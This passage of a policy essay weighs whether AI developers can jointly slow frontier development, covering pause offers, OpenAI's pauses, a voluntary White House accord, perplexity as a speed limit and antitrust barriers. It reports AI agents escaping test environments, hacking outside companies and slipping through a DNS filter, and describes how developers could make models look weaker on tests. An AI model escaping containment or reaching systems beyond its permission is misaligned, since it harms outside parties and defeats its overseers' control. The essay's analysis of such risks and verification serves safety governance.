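| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | High risk can make companies slow down | Companies see and respond to each other's speed |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Slow news or low trust can lead to certain disaster | Stopping is permanent and removes the danger |

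The models also give only limited support to the idea that safety requires fewer data centres. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are fewer companies than the critical number, it also makes AGI safer, because some of the resources go to safety. Gan's common rule limits the share of compute used for capability research but not the growth of compute. Developers would sell nearly all of the remaining compute to customers.

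## Can competitors slow down together?

Competitors can adopt a common limit on speed only if they are willing to accept one. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to human survival, asked all AI developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer stopped. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to mistrust, since no developer could be confident that the others would follow. In 2026 several developers said they would slow down if the others did, and OpenAI stopped some of its training without waiting for the others.

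### Offers with a condition

Hassabis and Amodei both said at Davos in January that they would rather slow down together than race. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It saw little use in pausing alone, because that would change who was in front and might let the least cautious developers catch up.

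On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". That month, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement did not ask for a slowdown itself. Pachocki and Kaplan both signed, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

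The offers became more specific in September. Pachocki said developers might have to slow down as AI took over more research and became harder to monitor (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had told staff OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and both Altman and Musk responded favourably.

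Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among developers in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He wants companies to take longer over each advance, and expects that progress will still seem fast. In November, he called stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable."

### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI had begun to slow down before most of these offers. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities, and it paused some work on the model, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and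 the early evidence about Astra as the reasons.

The next pause followed an incident on 20 September, which the Chinese news report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) describes. An agent that was supposed to look up information found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that translates internet addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot outside its test environment. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

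OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to other companies carried on as usual. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and frontier training has since run without live internet access.

During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

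### What the pauses cost

The August and September pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If OpenAI's progress had stopped completely for that long, and time horizons elsewhere had kept doubling every 3.6 months, its models' time horizon would have been about 15% shorter than without the pauses. The actual delay was probably smaller, because the August pause covered only some reinforcement learning. But OpenAI also abandoned the training run involved in the September incident and planned to start a new one, so it also lost some of the work done before the pause.

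OpenAI's August pause caused no obvious loss of position. Astra was on sale by 11 September, less than four weeks after the company announced the pause, and was so popular that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in order to save computing capacity. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the later GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic had also led in June, though on a different index. Mowshowitz sees a huge improvement in OpenAI's pretraining between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model.

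OpenAI's revenue stalled in October and November. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra may have contributed, but OpenAI's existing products stayed on sale, and its price cuts are another possible cause.

The test was also easy, because OpenAI's main rival slowed down too. Anthropic's models had also broken out of test environments, and the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended non-essential training. Siegler (2026) writes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Google had fallen behind again by August, and that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon had said they were comfortable with others leading.

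OpenAI's experience refutes the claim that no company can stop at all. It provides little evidence on whether a company could pause for six months, which would be longer than the roughly three-month gaps between the leading American companies in May.

### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September, while OpenAI's training was still paused, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls and audits:

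1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

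The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and left open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. A developer could satisfy every auditor and still double its pace. In Gan's model, developers race harder when they spend more on safety without a common limit. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

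OpenAI's conduct that day shows that the accord settled little. Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The same day, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make AI more independent, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* said that pacing would require both collective action by developers and government intervention, and promised detailed proposals.

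### Pacing without China

An agreement among American companies would leave out China. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can help after an accident, but it doesn't slow AI development in either country. Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*The Star*, 2026).

How much of their lead American developers would lose by slowing down together depends on how long the slowdown lasts. The best Chinese models are four to eight months behind, so a one-month pause would preserve most of the lead, while a one-year halt could eliminate it. Slowing to half speed would have an effect somewhere between the two, and would reduce the lead less if Chinese developers depend partly on copying American models.

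Sacks argues that even a domestic regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, August 2026). Kokotajlo thinks the United States should adopt rules at home before it makes a deal with China. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote with several co-authors, describes the two countries agreeing to be very open about their AI research, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In a Lawfare podcast recorded in August, Kokotajlo called it a possible regret that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before this deal, because China is more likely to agree once the United States has put a good version of the measures into practice.

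Nobody has tested either prediction. But a domestic limit would at least let American officials find out whether they can verify compliance with it before they have to rely on the same methods in China.

### What an agreement on pace would need

To slow down together, companies need a quantity to measure, a way to check it, a penalty for cheating, and legal permission. Anthropic adds that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it, and who decides.

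Amodei's first step is meant to solve the problem of checking. He wants evaluators such as METR to have the same access as employees, as supervisors do inside some banks, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. But in the first big assessment, Kahn reports, Anthropic did not let METR publish the company's own estimate of its progress on fundamental algorithms, which is close to what a rival would want to know before agreeing to slow down.

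A penalty has to outweigh what a company could gain by cheating:

chance of getting caught × penalty > gain from cheating

If racing in secret is worth $10 billion to a company and evaluators would catch it half the time, the penalty must exceed $20 billion to deter it. Companies acting on their own can threaten a cheater only by saying they will start racing again, which would also hurt the companies that kept their word. A government could impose fines or block a release. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

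### Perplexity as the measure

Pachocki proposed a quantity to measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and hoped the field could agree on common limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the test records the probability p that it gave to the token that did. For a text of N tokens:

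log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is the pretraining loss that METR analysed, and lower is better.

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German explainer, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) give some of OpenAI's values, measured on its own code. The middle columns below are calculated from the formula, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

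| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | About 50% | Further transformative capabilities, which it expects |

Companies could turn this into a speed limit by agreeing on how much the figure may fall each year. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the rate METR found for OpenAI's models since February 2026, and about two years and nine months at the earlier rate.

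Developers can get around a limit on compute by using their chips more efficiently. A limit on perplexity would capture such gains, because better algorithms lower perplexity even if compute stays the same. Cotra calls perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around.

### How a developer could get around it

Under a limit based on perplexity, developers would want their models to look worse than they are, whereas on an ordinary benchmark they are tempted to make them look better. They could make a model's perplexity look worse in several ways.

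The simplest is to change how the model divides text into tokens. Suppose the logarithms for a file of 1,000 characters add up to 190. If the model divides the file into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.76. If it uses 200 longer tokens and predicts the file equally well, its log-perplexity is 0.95, and a model capable of groundbreaking mathematics appears weaker than GPT-4. Dividing by the number of characters instead fixes this, because the result is 0.19 either way. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

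A developer could also deliberately make its model unsure during the test, or submit a weaker model and keep the best one for its own research. To prevent this, evaluators would have to run the test themselves on every large model the developer has.

The test also needs text that no model has been trained on. OpenAI can use its own private code, but its rivals can't use that code without seeing it, so a neutral body would have to collect new material and keep it secret. If the limit were measured only on code, a model might get much better at biology without the measurement showing it.

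Even an honestly measured perplexity score would miss a lot. Pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit on perplexity would have barely slowed the arrival of models that reason at length. The score also leaves out how many copies of a model a company runs and how long each one works on a problem. It doesn't measure danger either. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which value, so a limit of 0.70 would be a guess about what is safe.

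Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is useful, even if companies' scores are not comparable at first, because each company's own scores would show whether it was speeding up. That would be enough for an agreement in which each company limits its own rate of improvement. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of capability, which would detect progress in reasoning but are easier to train for. Limiting progress on both would make evasion harder, because a developer would have to hide its progress on two different kinds of test.

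### Is it legal to slow down together?

American antitrust law may forbid the kind of agreement most likely to work. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would agree not to develop or release products.

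Felstead explains that the legal risk grows with commitment. A company that decides on its own to pause, as OpenAI did, runs little risk. Separate contracts between each company and an auditor who can order pauses are easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. A formal agreement is riskiest because the promises, checks and penalties that would make it effective are also evidence that it exists.

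Companies that agreed to a pause might not be able to defend it in court on safety grounds. An association of engineers once defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. A court might be more sympathetic if the risks to outsiders were catastrophic, but a company relying on that defense would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

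On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). By Felstead's reasoning, the subscribers will probably need evidence of more than similar speeches, since companies that respond separately to public pressure have not made an agreement. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even talks about slowing down.

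Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Both can be right, because companies can improve their own safeguards or pause alone without permission, but may need it before agreeing on a pace with each other. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

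Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because developers who obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei's proposed speed limits would work this way and would also provide the penalty that a voluntary agreement lacks.

### Who gains from a slower race?

Sceptics think talk of slowing down serves the companies that are ahead. Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting to investors of a $30 trillion potential market while its chief executive called for restraint. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that Amodei's fears conveniently crush his competition. Siegler lists cynics' other explanations, such as a wish to cut spending before going public or a shortage of compute. OpenAI was short of compute the week Altman's talk of a joint pause became public.

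The suspicion has some support in economics. In the contest for a $3 trillion prize, every company could expect to make more if all of them spent less. This is why agreements between competitors are suspect under antitrust law, and the companies would still profit from such an agreement if their fear of catastrophe were sincere.

But a long slowdown could also hurt the leaders. Anthropic needs rapid growth to meet its spending commitments, and Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI. Pachocki also published perplexity figures that a purely self-interested company would have had reason to keep secret.

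Who benefits from a limit depends more on its design than on the motives of whoever proposes it. If every company froze its training, the leader would keep its lead. Expensive licences and tests would burden newcomers more than rich incumbents. A cap on how capable models may be would instead hold back the leader first and let the followers catch up.
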